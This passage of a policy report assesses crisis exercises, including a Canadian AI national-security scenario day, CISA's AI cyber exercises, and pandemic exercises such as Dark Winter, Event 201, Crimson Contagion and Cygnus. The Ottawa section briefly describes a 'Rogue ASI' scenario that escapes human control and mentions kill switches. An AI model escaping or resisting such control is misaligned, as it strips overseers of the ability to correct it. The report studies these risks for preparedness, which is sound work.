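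The same calculation gives a different result for expensive measures. A law that cost the economy $5 billion would have to halve the damage to break even at the 5% odds, and at 0.5% it couldn't break even. So an invented scenario may be reason enough to draw up a contact list and practise using it, but Congress should want independent evidence before passing a law that a company recommends based on such a scenario.

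### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

Canada's government has tried a broader kind of exercise. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, brought about 30 people together in Ottawa for a full day. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, published in 2026, describe how the organisers built the scenarios. They combined five rates of AI progress up to 2030, two levels of human control over AI, and three possibilities for how many companies or states would be at the frontier. That gives 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3), from which they developed five scenarios:

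- **AI Stall:** AI is only slightly more capable than today, but more reliable and in use almost everywhere.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI outperforms people at many computer tasks and may be one breakthrough away from AGI.
- **Hypercompetition:** Two or more companies or states each control a superintelligent AI.
- **Hyperpower:** A single company or state controls the only one.
- **Rogue ASI:** Nobody can control the artificial superintelligence (ASI) that someone has built.

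The organisers favoured extreme scenarios because they considered them harder to handle and more neglected. They thought it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, at least if it arrived soon. They still included two scenarios in which people do control one, because some companies and policymakers are counting on that outcome.

The participants discussed the risks of each future and what governments should do. Nobody played a rival or had to commit to a decision, so the day's discussion could produce ideas but couldn't test how officials would act in a crisis.

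Some of the participants' ideas were good. Those who discussed the stall scenario concluded that the spread of existing AI would transform national security even without better models, and that security services might adapt too slowly. When they considered a superintelligence under American control, they saw nuclear war as the main risk, because an adversary might strike before the gap in power grew too wide. They also thought a conflict could start merely because a country was believed to have superintelligence. Governments would therefore benefit from a way to check such claims even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible. Participants also warned that an owner who agreed to destroy the system might only pretend to do so and keep using it in secret.

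When China was the country in control, some participants called this the worst thing that could possibly happen, and nobody identified a benefit. In the American version, some had suggested that a superintelligence might solve every problem, though others doubted it. Since the main difference was which country had control, the contrast is more informative about whom the participants trusted than about AI. It may be sensible for Canadian officials to trust an ally more, but that judgement does not replace an analysis of what each government would do.

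Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort responses into "no regrets" actions, like those that RAND's players looked for, and "necessary bets", which would matter most in a particular scenario. The no-regrets actions include monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, strengthening cyberdefences and keeping physical copies of important knowledge in case the internet has to be shut down. The necessary bets include kill switches, citizen defence brigades and an international agreement that could enforce a ban on developing superintelligence. They suggest that governments may need to start on both lists as soon as possible, since the costs are modest compared with the stakes.

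That advice avoids some hard choices. One bet is to speed up AI adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while another is to agree on international limits on how far society automates, if they prove necessary. Even the no-regrets list encourages widespread use of reliable AI, although participants in the stall discussion worried that dependence on the same few systems would create single points of failure. Unlike a cabinet, the participants in Ottawa did not have to decide which of these worries mattered more.

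The central recommendation is that governments prepare for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The organisers had already put superintelligence by 2030 into most of the scenarios, so the players didn't arrive at this date themselves. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue separately that even a 5% chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan. But a commentary in Policy Forum (2026), a Canadian series on national security, says the exercise "concluded" that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. A reader could easily take that for an official forecast, which is close to the mistake Lawson describes.

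The exercise has had little visible effect on policy so far. Canada published a new AI strategy in June 2026, and Policy Forum Politique (2026), the French edition of the series, notes that the strategy covers the economic benefits of AI at length but does not address security or military matters. In February 2026, Policy Horizons Canada, the government foresight unit whose staff had facilitated two of the Ottawa groups, released four AI scenarios of its own in *Foresight on AI* (2026), which presents them as tools for questioning assumptions and not as predictions. Officials may also have made classified plans, but no public document appears to trace one to the exercise.

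### CISA's two exercises and the playbook

In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gathered more than 50 AI experts from government and industry at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour tabletop exercise about a cyberattack involving an AI system. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hosted a second exercise in San Francisco that September. The players worked through how companies and agencies would share information and coordinate their response.

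In January 2025 CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which drew on both exercises. It sets out what companies should tell CISA about attacks on AI systems or newly found weaknesses in them, and what CISA will do with the information. Sharing is voluntary. At least for cyber incidents, the playbook fills much the same gap that the company found in the fictional crisis at the start of this report.

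CISA had already planned the playbook when it held the first exercise, so the exercises improved the document but did not reveal the need for one. The planning probably helped, because the agency already had an owner for the document and a use for the players' comments when the exercises began.

The playbook is also an example of a fix that weakened after publication. It relies partly on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Congress let that law expire at the end of September 2025 and didn't revive it until mid-November. During those weeks, a company that followed the playbook would have had less legal protection than its lawyers expected.

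### Plans required by law

Lawmakers have begun to require AI companies to plan for incidents. California's AI transparency law, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to report them to the state, but it doesn't require them to rehearse their response. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on detecting, investigating and reporting such incidents. OpenAI (2026) says it wrote the framework to show how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice.

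Other industries have such a duty. American nuclear power plants have to hold a full emergency exercise with state and local authorities every two years, and federal officials evaluate it. Under a similar rule for AI companies, an official could watch a company respond to a mock theft of model weights, with the CEO acting in their own role, and check a year later whether the company had fixed what went wrong.

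## Dark Winter: a smallpox exercise and the policy that followed

Outsiders know very little about what officials did after the AI exercises, most of which are recent. Dark Winter took place in June 2001, so there has been much more time to see what followed. Twelve prominent Americans spent two days at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, playing the National Security Council during a smallpox attack. Within 18 months the US government had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population and announced a campaign to vaccinate health workers. The exercise contributed to these decisions, though the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters probably contributed more. The exercise also projected a million deaths, based on an infection rate that many scientists considered far too high.

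### Former officials in familiar roles

Few players in AI exercises have known their roles as well as those in Dark Winter did. Sam Nunn, a former senator who had chaired the Armed Services Committee, played the president. James Woolsey and William Sessions, former directors of the CIA and the FBI, played their old jobs. Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. *Dark Winter*, a web page from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which helped design the exercise, also lists five journalists, who questioned the president at a press conference.

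*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) is the designers' account of the exercise. They wanted to examine the problems senior policymakers would face if a biological attack started outbreaks of a highly contagious disease. The players had to agree on a strategy and make decisions, which the organisers worked into the later scenario as far as they could. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, two of the main designers, also played the officials who briefed the council on the epidemic.

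Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it, and doctors had no treatment. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, so the designers assumed that 80% of Americans could catch the disease. In the scenario, attackers have infected 3,000 people at shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta. The country has 12 million usable doses of vaccine for about 285 million people.

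### Three meetings in two weeks

The exercise consisted of three council meetings. The figures below come from the script, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001).

| Date in the scenario | Cases | States affected | Deaths | Vaccine left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2002 | 20 confirmed, 30 suspected | 3 | None reported | 12 million doses |
| 15 December | 2,000 | 15 | 300 | 1.25 million |
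| 22 December | 16,000 | 25 | 1,000, including 200 from the vaccine | None |

At the first meeting, the players chose between three plans for the vaccine. The narrowest covered only patients' contacts and essential workers, and would leave 8.9 million doses. The broadest would vaccinate everyone in the three cities and send doses to every state at once, leaving 1.4 million. The players chose the narrowest plan, a method called ring vaccination, which had helped eradicate smallpox. They also decided to inform the public immediately and to send another aircraft carrier group to the Persian Gulf, where Iraq was threatening Kuwait.

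By the second meeting, most of the vaccine was gone. The organisers told the players that political pressure had overridden the plan to use it sparingly. Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania had received a million doses each, and 12 other states half a million each. Another 1.75 million had gone to the armed forces and the National Guard, bringing the total to 10.75 million. Hospitals were overwhelmed, a riot at a vaccination site had killed two people, and the secretary of state was in hospital.

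The players then argued about who should control the National Guard. Lakoff recounts in *Unprepared*, a book on global health emergencies, that one council member wanted the president to take command of the Guard because states were sealing their borders. When a governor objected, the attorney general replied that "this question got settled at Appomattox", where the main Confederate army surrendered in the Civil War. The council nevertheless left control of the Guard and quarantine decisions to the states. It also accepted four million vaccine doses from Russia and started an emergency programme to make more.

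By the third meeting the vaccine had run out, and the next doses were at least four weeks away. Officials estimated that each patient had 100 contacts, so they would have had to trace 1.6 million people. An Iraqi defector blamed Iraq for the attack, and newspapers received anonymous letters threatening more attacks unless American forces left the region. The players saw a projection of three million cases and a million deaths by 6 February. The exercise ended there, with the epidemic still growing.

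### The lessons and where they came from

O'Toole and colleagues concluded that leaders were unfamiliar with biological attacks and the options for responding to them. The shortage of vaccine left them with few choices. They would need constant advice from doctors and public health experts. Federal and state authorities might have conflicting priorities and be unsure of their powers. Ending an epidemic would depend on what citizens did, so leaders had to win their trust.

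That last lesson was hard to reconcile with some of the players' options. The council's advisers recommended compulsory isolation for smallpox patients and penalties for spreading dangerous information. A memo to the attorney general discussed forced vaccination and martial law. Nunn later told Congress that isolation was the only strategy left once the vaccine ran out, "but you don't know who to isolate".

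The designers drew these lessons from a single run, based on what players said during the exercise and in later testimony and interviews. Lakoff also points out that the designers had directed players' attention to problems that biodefence specialists had already identified, including the vaccine shortage and the lack of plans for coordinating federal and state officials. The exercise therefore can't independently confirm those problems. The argument about the National Guard is better evidence, because people who had held high office disagreed about who was in charge, and lawyers could examine that question without accepting the rest of the scenario.

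Lakoff adds that no decision available to the players could have averted disaster. The organisers let decisions change the details of the story, but the council would still have lost if it had chosen the most generous plan at the first meeting. That was reasonable for showing leaders what a shortage feels like, but it meant that the exercise couldn't be used to compare strategies.

### Why the designers chose ten

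The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten other people. Duffy (2003), retelling the exercise for *Backwoods Home* magazine, gives their reasons. They looked at 34 outbreaks that began when a traveller brought smallpox into a country that no longer had it. Of these, 24 happened in winter, when the disease spreads most easily. The designers picked the six that most resembled their scenario, each of which had between 10 and 19 second-generation cases. They called ten a conservative estimate because Americans travelled a lot, few had any immunity, and few American doctors had ever seen smallpox.

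Most historical outbreaks were much smaller. Across 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War, first-generation patients infected a median of two people each, with a range of 0 to 38. J. Michael Lane, a former director of the smallpox eradication programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, a modelling study, treats two to five infections per patient as plausible. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* uses the highest of these estimates, 6.87, which comes from earlier work that gave a range of 4.52 to 10.1.

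The designers' point about immunity was reasonable, since many people in the historical outbreaks had been vaccinated and a patient in the United States in 2001 would probably have infected more people. If half of the earlier patients' contacts were immune, a rate of two infections per patient would become 3.2 in a population with only 20% immunity (2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5). This adjustment alone would raise the rate from two to ten only if 84% of the earlier contacts had been immune. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) also reports that when smallpox reached places that no longer had it, it spread mainly to close family, even where many people were unvaccinated.

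If the 6.87 estimate assumes a population with no immunity, as such figures usually do, it has to be lowered to about 5.5 when 20% of people are immune. That is high enough to make the designers' worry understandable, but well short of ten.

### The outbreak in Yugoslavia

The designers relied particularly on a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia, which Barrett (2006) examines in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*. A man returning from a pilgrimage to Mecca infected 11 people in Kosovo. Those 11 led to 142 cases in the next generation, or about 13 each, which is even higher than the designers' figure. But the country had only 174 cases in total, so the 142 patients led to about 21 more, or 0.15 each. The rate fell sharply once the authorities vaccinated the population and isolated patients and their contacts.

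The disease went unrecognised for most of the time that the first 11 patients were infecting others. In Dark Winter, doctors confirmed smallpox on 9 December, eight days after the attack. According to the players' briefing, symptoms start 9 to 17 days after infection and patients become contagious when the rash appears, so nearly all second-generation infections would have happened after the whole country had heard the news. The designers applied a rate from an undetected outbreak to one that dominated television coverage. Lane called the assumption that the sick would not be effectively isolated "totally unrealistic".

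The designers could reply that Yugoslavia, with foreign help, had enough vaccine for its 21 million people, while the council had run out. Barrett, otherwise critical of the exercise, agrees that without that help Yugoslavia might have had an epidemic like Dark Winter's. An attack that infected 3,000 people at once could also overwhelm contact tracers and the hospitals that isolate patients. In Meschede, Germany, in 1970, a patient with an unusual cough infected 19 people from a hospital bed. A rate of ten new infections per patient was therefore possible for a while, but it was a poor choice for several generations of spread.

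Barrett's main criticism is that the designers took the infection rate from Yugoslavia and left out the reasons for it. Kosovo had about 5% of the country's population and 71% of its cases. It had few clinics, and many ethnic Albanians distrusted the government too much to name their contacts. Most of the vaccination teams were soldiers, few of whom spoke Albanian. Yet the man who brought the disease home infected none of the 37 passengers on his bus and none of the 21 members of his household. An infection rate depends on social conditions as well as the virus, and a health department can improve some of those conditions before an attack.

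### What the rate does over three generations

The table starts with the 3,000 people infected in the attack and follows three more generations of spread. Like the projection shown to the players, it assumes nothing slows the disease. Deaths are 30% of all cases, including the first 3,000.

| People infected by each patient | Second generation | Third generation | Fourth generation | Total deaths |
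|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 13,500 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 | 36,000 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 375,000 | 140,000 |
| 6.87 | 21,000 | 142,000 | 973,000 | 341,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

At a transmission rate of ten, the fourth generation of cases is 37 times as large as at a rate of three, because the difference multiplies with each generation. Even a rate of three would mean 36,000 deaths, so a designer doesn't need the higher figure to confront a president with a severe two-week crisis. A later smallpox exercise, Atlantic Storm, used three. One of its organisers told Relias Media, in *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack*, that the problem was big enough with conservative estimates.

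Lakoff writes that the designers chose the Yugoslav rate because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely. That would be acceptable in a worst-case exercise if everyone understood it as one. But the players read on a slide that "historically" a single case had infected 13 to 20 others, which was true only of unusual outbreaks. On its page, the Center for Health Security now describes the model's inputs as fictional.

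### From Andrews to the White House

Nunn and other players described the exercise to a House subcommittee in July 2001. After watching the organisers' video of the simulated outbreak, the chairman asked his staff how the players had finally controlled the epidemic, and the staff told him that the players hadn't. According to Pitt Med, a University of Pittsburgh magazine, few people heard about the exercise at first, and most of those who did were not very alarmed.

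This changed after September 11. Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes within weeks and asked for a briefing. The organisers also briefed Tom Ridge, who led the new homeland security effort, and senior members of Congress. While the anthrax letters were still in the news, U.S. senators watched a presentation on Dark Winter before the session recorded in *Senate Hearing 107-431*. The senator who opened the session called the presentation "riveting". Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld mentioned the exercise several times.

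As the story spread, people tended to leave out the uncertainty. The script calls the projected cases and deaths "highly speculative", and Hamburg, who had played the health secretary, told a Senate committee that the exercise simulated a worst case. Duffy's retelling opens with a million Americans dead within seven weeks, although only 1,000 had died in the scenario when play stopped.

It is difficult to separate the exercise's influence from that of the attacks. In the 11 weeks between Dark Winter and September 11, the visible result was a congressional hearing. Governments rarely change course that quickly, so the exercise might have had more effect on its own given more time, but the vice president asked for a briefing only after a real attack.

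Dark Winter may have had more influence on which disease officials worried about. The attacks used anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person, yet smallpox became a priority. But Lakoff describes a meeting in 1999, two years before the exercise, at which government biodefence experts unanimously named smallpox as the main biological threat. Barrett says that briefings on Dark Winter won White House support for a national vaccination campaign, but cites only SourceWatch, a wiki. It seems likely that the attacks made officials want a plan against bioterrorism and the exercise gave them a vivid case to plan for.

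### A stockpile and a campaign

The CDC had ordered 40 million doses of new smallpox vaccine before the exercise, and the players' briefing mentioned the contract. In November 2001, after the anthrax attacks, the health department ordered another 155 million, aiming to have a dose for every American. The decision to rebuild the stockpile therefore came before the exercise, though the exercise may have made the larger order easier to justify.

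On 13 December 2002 the White House announced mandatory smallpox vaccination for half a million military personnel and voluntary vaccination for half a million health workers. Scientific American reported that the whole plan aimed to reach 10.5 million people in phases and was based partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models. The campaign for health workers ended early, in June 2003, after 38,257 had received the vaccine, less than 8% of the target. Several hospitals had refused to take part because the vaccine contains a live virus that could infect vulnerable patients. Many health workers doubted that an attack was likely, and the CDC had reported more than 50 heart complications.

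The stockpile was a sound decision even if the designers assumed the wrong infection rate. Ending past outbreaks took a median of 2,155 doses per case. If a large outbreak needed as many, 12 million doses would cover about 5,600 cases. The Dark Winter attack would produce 9,000 cases by the second generation even if each patient infected only two people. In the exercise, the vaccine had almost run out by 15 December, five days before the second generation was due to appear. Stored vaccine also harms nobody, so buying it is close to what RAND's players call a no-regret action.

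Vaccinating millions of people before an attack will harm some of them even if the attack never comes. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 1% chance of an attack like the one in Dark Winter, and that vaccinating 10.5 million people beforehand would prevent 5% of the deaths. If each patient infects ten people, the campaign saves 500 lives on average (0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 deaths). If each infects three, it saves 18. In the exercise, roughly 12 million doses of the vaccine killed 200 people, which would mean about 175 deaths among 10.5 million people. The campaign is clearly worthwhile if each patient infects ten people, but it kills far more people than it saves if each infects three.

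An exercise can thus help change policy without improving it, and a policy that depends on a scenario's numbers can be only as sound as those numbers. According to Barrett's summary of their testimony, the players had asked not only for vaccine but also for stronger public health services, clearer laws and candid information for the public. He finds that these other requests had much less effect than the alarm. He cites a survey of 539 local health agencies in which 53% said that preparing for bioterrorism had taken significant resources away from work such as prenatal care and school immunisation.

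Lane had recommended vaccinating about 40,000 first responders in advance and, if an attack came, each patient's contacts. The government ended up vaccinating close to that number of health workers, mainly because hospitals and staff had declined to take part.

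## Event 201, Crimson Contagion and Exercise Cygnus: exercises before COVID-19

No smallpox attack followed Dark Winter, so nobody found out how well the new stockpile would have worked. But COVID-19 arrived within four years of several large British and American outbreak exercises, two of which used a coronavirus. These exercises are the closest thing to a natural test of whether rehearsal helps a government, though a loose one, because nobody can know how 2020 would have gone without them.

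| Exercise | Date | Disease in the scenario | Who took part | Time until the first reports from Wuhan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (UK) | February 2016 | MERS, a known coronavirus | Health officials | 3 years 10 months |
| Cygnus (UK) | October 2016 | Influenza | More than 950 people, including ministers | 3 years 2 months |
| Crimson Contagion (US) | January to August 2019 | Influenza | 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and others | 4½ months |
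| Event 201 (New York) | October 2019 | An invented coronavirus | 15 leaders from business, government and health | 10 weeks |

### An invented coronavirus in New York

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held Event 201 on 18 October 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as co-hosts. The exercise lasted three and a half hours. Open Philanthropy helped fund both this exercise and RAND's Robot Insurgency. The players included George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention; a deputy director of its American counterpart; and Avril Haines, a former US deputy national security advisor. Others came from companies such as Marriott, UPS and Johnson & Johnson, and Lufthansa's player was its pandemic coordinator.

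They acted as a team convened to recommend actions to limit the economic and social damage of a pandemic.

The organisers of Event 201 showed the players recorded news broadcasts, briefed them, and led discussions on medical supplies, trade and travel, finance, and communications. About 130 invited guests watched in the room, and anyone could watch online.

In the scenario, a new coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people on Brazilian farms. It resembles the virus that causes SARS, but people with mild symptoms spread it more easily. It spreads rapidly through crowded South American cities, and air travellers carry it to Portugal, the United States and China, then to many other countries. In the first months, cases double every week.

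| | Event 201 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | New coronavirus, modelled largely on SARS | New coronavirus, related to the SARS virus |
| Hidden spread | By people with mild symptoms | By people with mild symptoms or none |
| Deaths | 65 million in 18 months | About 22 million by 2023, counting deaths above the normal number |
| Vaccine | None in the first year | First public vaccinations in December 2020 |
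| Control | Some countries succeed at first, but all eventually fail | Taiwan and South Korea limited the early spread |

The exercise's fictional virus closely resembled the real one, but the organisers didn't need inside knowledge to choose it. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, notes that the World Health Organization had listed SARS and MERS among its priorities for urgent research in 2017 and 2018. The exercise's death toll was about three times the real one, and over a shorter period. Early in the pandemic, Nautilus' *The good and bad news of a coronavirus pandemic model* called the exercise's figure "likely far too high".

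A wrong death toll matters less here than it did in Dark Winter, because the organisers' advice would make sense for a much smaller pandemic. They made seven recommendations:

1. Governments and companies should agree in advance how to use companies' logistics, distribution and communications in a pandemic.
2. Countries and industry should enlarge international stockpiles of vaccines and drugs so that poorer countries get a share.
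3. Countries and transport companies should keep travel and trade going.
4. Governments should pay for faster development and manufacturing of vaccines, treatments and tests.
5. Business leaders should press governments to prepare.
6. International organisations should make more emergency money available and allow more flexible use of it.
7. Governments and media companies should find ways to counter false information.

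In their second recommendation, the organisers warned that countries might not want to part with scarce supplies. This problem arose in 2021, when rich countries bought up much of the early vaccine supply.

The third recommendation looks much less sound. The organisers listed "unjustified border measures" and the closure of shops and other businesses among the harmful reactions to earlier outbreaks. Yet Hallett reports that Taiwan limited the spread of COVID-19 by combining early travel restrictions with rapid testing and quarantine. The organisers had reason to warn against panic, since closing a border is costly and does little once a virus is spreading widely within the country. But a government that followed their advice literally could have missed the few weeks when restrictions were most useful.

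None of the four discussions covered testing and isolation, school closures or stay-at-home orders, which took up much of governments' time in 2020. The topics reflected the organisers' interest in cooperation between governments and business, and a coronavirus scenario could have supported quite different ones.

Event 201 was poorly set up to improve decisions. Its recommendations had no named owners or deadlines, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security announced them in January 2020, after the outbreak had begun. The organisers, though, wanted to educate leaders and the public, which they distinguished from testing an organisation's procedures. They do not appear to have published any follow-up on what the 15 players did differently in 2020.

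### The cost of a lucky resemblance

By 24 January 2020, people were asking the Center whether it had predicted the outbreak in China. The Center replied in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that it had modelled a fictional pandemic and had explicitly said it was not making a prediction. Conspiracy theorists claimed that the organisers had planned the pandemic. The Western Standard, a Canadian news site, was still pointing to the timing after May 2022, although it also quoted the denial.

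The timing is weak evidence of anything, because an organization that rehearses plausible disasters for 20 years will probably rehearse one shortly before it happens. The Center had already held three similar exercises, including Dark Winter, and no matching pandemic had followed any of them.

The suspicion still did harm, because health agencies need people to trust them in a pandemic. The seventh recommendation made this worse by asking media companies to suppress false messages, which people who already distrusted the organisers could read as a plan to silence them. An AI company that livestreamed an exercise about an escaped model would face the same suspicion if a model later escaped.

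### Crimson Contagion and the government's missing powers

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) organised Crimson Contagion as two tabletop exercises, a seminar and, in August 2019, a four-day functional exercise. In a functional exercise, staff coordinate a response much as they would in a real emergency, but nobody treats patients or ships supplies. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes the scenario, in which a new strain of bird flu spreads from person to person around the world.

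The Crimson Contagion scenario projected 110 million sick Americans and 586,000 deaths, according to *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, a New York Times article republished by Pulse Uganda. COVID-19 had killed about that many Americans by May 2021. The match is partly luck, since the designers were modelling influenza, but they had evidently chosen a reasonable scale.

Many of the difficulties that HHS recorded came back within months.

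| HHS's finding in 2019 | Events in 2020 |
|---|---|
| HHS would lead the response but had no way to direct other departments. | FEMA took over coordination from HHS in March. |
| HHS would immediately need more than $10 billion for vaccines and other supplies. | Congress's first emergency package, worth $8.3 billion, became law on 6 March, about eight weeks after scientists published the virus's genome. |
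| FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund would probably not be available. | President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, which gave the response access to the fund. |
| The country could neither make nor import enough masks, needles and drugs. | Hospitals ran short of masks, and states bid against one another for supplies. |
| States didn't know how to request federal supplies or why officials refused some requests. | Governors complained about small and unpredictable deliveries from the national stockpile. |

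The finding about the Disaster Relief Fund was too pessimistic. HHS reasoned that an influenza pandemic did not count as a major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, but the president later used that law for COVID-19. The finding was still useful because it raised a legal question. If lawyers had settled it in 2019, officials could have planned around the answer.

The findings on leadership and supplies held up better. They also didn't depend much on the disease, since nurses need masks for either virus and a department that has no authority over others has the same problem in any pandemic.

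### Four and a half months to fix it

Crimson Contagion's functional exercise ended on 16 August 2019, and HHS had a draft report by October. Robert Kadlec, the official in charge, signed the final report's foreword on 9 December. He wrote that the commitment people had shown "will translate into lives saved", and asked the participants to write workable solutions into their policies, plans and systems. China reported the Wuhan cases three weeks later, at the end of December.

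Some of the problems would have taken only weeks to fix. HHS and FEMA had used separate information systems, and both had sent briefings to the White House, so people weren't sure which was official. The two agencies could have agreed on one briefing before Christmas, and HHS could have given every state the same form for requesting supplies. A new mask factory would have taken longer, and Congress would have had to pass a law to provide more than $10 billion before there was an emergency.

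HuffPost, summarising the New York Times article, reported that the administration took little action on many of the lessons. That criticism is fair for the simple fixes but much less fair for manufacturing, at least when counting from August 2019. The government had, however, had years to work on the question of authority. HHS had designed the exercises because the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks had already shown that the country was poorly prepared for emergencies that FEMA did not lead.

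The players and evaluators found real weaknesses and recorded them clearly, so the failure was mainly in fixing them. HHS also kept the findings from people who might have pressed for fixes. The draft was marked "not to be disclosed", and the department released the final report in September 2020, after a Freedom of Information Act request.

Some of the practice may still have helped. HHS and FEMA staff worked closely together during the exercise and learned what each agency could do, which could have made it easier for FEMA to take over the response in March. Officials also found that they could hold high-level meetings online. Nobody appears to have measured either benefit.

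### Exercise Cygnus: a severe influenza in week seven

The British government had much longer to act on Exercise Cygnus. For three days in October 2016, officials, health workers and emergency planners responded to a fictional influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. They worked from their usual offices where possible, communicated by phone and email, and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Ministers chaired two of the meetings. The scenario's death toll was also about right, as officials had counted more than 225,000 UK deaths involving COVID-19 by June 2023.

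Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official account of Exercise Cygnus, reports that some participating organisations were missing plans or had finished them too recently to train for them. One participant said there were "too many plans" and wondered whether they contradicted each other. Local responders doubted that social care could take in all the patients hospitals would need to discharge. In spring 2020, English hospitals discharged thousands of patients to care homes before routine testing began.

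Participants also discussed mass burials and "population triage", which means deciding which groups of patients get treatment when hospitals can't treat everyone. Public Health England found no sign that they had considered how the public might react. The exercise had no rolling news coverage to prompt them, though organisers could have added it with a few injects.

Public Health England concluded that Britain's emergency command structures were a sound basis for a response. But the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It drew 22 detailed lessons under four broad recommendations:

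- Write a single overview of who does what in a pandemic.
- Prepare changes to the law that would let services work more flexibly.
- Study how the public would react to a very severe pandemic.
- Build the capacity to move extra staff and resources to hospitals, social care and the management of deaths.

### How the work stopped

Unlike the organisers of Event 201, the British government set up a body to act on the lessons. Hallett traces what became of it:

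- **February 2017:** Prime Minister Theresa May chaired a ministerial committee that ordered a programme of work. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion, that the country's plans were insufficient. The committee never met again.
- **March 2017:** Officials set up the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to run the programme, with a deadline of early 2018.
- **August 2017:** A senior official warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources.
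- **April 2018:** Two ministers reported that much remained to do and set out another year of work.
- **November 2018 to November 2019:** The board did not meet. Officials were busy with Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal.
- **23 January 2020:** The board met for the first time in the COVID-19 crisis.

Yellowhammer was only part of the cause, because the board had missed its first deadline before that work took over. Hallett also found that governments had repeatedly moved staff from long-term preparation to more urgent events. Officials in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also failed to finish their work. In November 2019 an internal email in Northern Ireland called the state of its civil emergency team "dire".

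According to a government analysis that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published, eight of the 22 lessons had been fully addressed by June 2020, six had been partly addressed and eight were still in progress. Hallett therefore counts 14 as incomplete. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) stated in November 2020 that the government had "taken forward" actions on all 22, which is compatible with the earlier analysis because the government could take actions forward for years without finishing them.

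Even "complete" sometimes meant very little, as these entries from the June 2020 analysis show.

| Lesson | Official status | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hold regular meetings of the four nations' health ministers and chief medical officers | Complete | They were meeting because of COVID-19. |
| Plan for a surge of patients in the worst case | Complete | Officials had written internal briefing papers. As of November 2019, the NHS was still developing guidance for its services. |
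| Examine the effects of staff absence | Complete | Officials had reviewed key sectors and written a checklist for businesses, but had paused work on sharing it. |
| Develop local arrangements for distributing antiviral drugs | Ongoing | The NHS had drafted a specification for collection points and had an agreement in principle. |

An auditor who only counted completed actions would not have known whether an action had produced a briefing paper for officials or instructions a hospital could use. To check the second lesson properly, someone would have had to visit a hospital and ask its managers to show how they would find the extra beds.

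An unfinished programme can also reassure people who ought to worry. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that hearing about Cygnus and the readiness board had been "reassuring" because there was a structure with resources to do the work. The board stopped meeting about four months after he took the job. A new minister who had never heard of Cygnus might have asked more questions.

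### Exercise Alice and the actions nobody owned

Eight months before Cygnus, British officials rehearsed a large outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease that had spread through South Korean hospitals in 2015. The Department of Health commissioned the exercise because the chief medical officer was worried about such an outbreak. The aim was to explore the challenges it would pose and find gaps in the planning, according to Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016).

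The scenario began with three hospital patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Hallett reports that participants asked how South Korea had managed its outbreak, during which the authorities had quarantined about 17,000 people and checked travellers' temperatures. They discussed isolating people in hotels, the legal right to restrict movement, and whether asking people to stay at home and phoning them daily would be enough. Four years later, ministers had to decide quickly on versions of all these measures.

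Exercise Alice produced 12 actions, including developing a test for MERS with a plan to expand its use, writing a briefing on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to assign the actions but didn't. Its most senior official told the inquiry that staff had partly carried out some of them. They never wrote the briefing or the comparison. UKHSA (2023), the successor to Public Health England, said that several actions had been outside its predecessor's remit and pointed to the MERS guidance that Public Health England had published.

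Exercise Alice shows how much it can matter to give every corrective action an owner and a deadline, as FEMA requires. The participants identified the right country to learn from, and someone recorded it, but the work had no owner. That left nobody to defend it when the department later paused its study of East Asian quarantine to save staff time.

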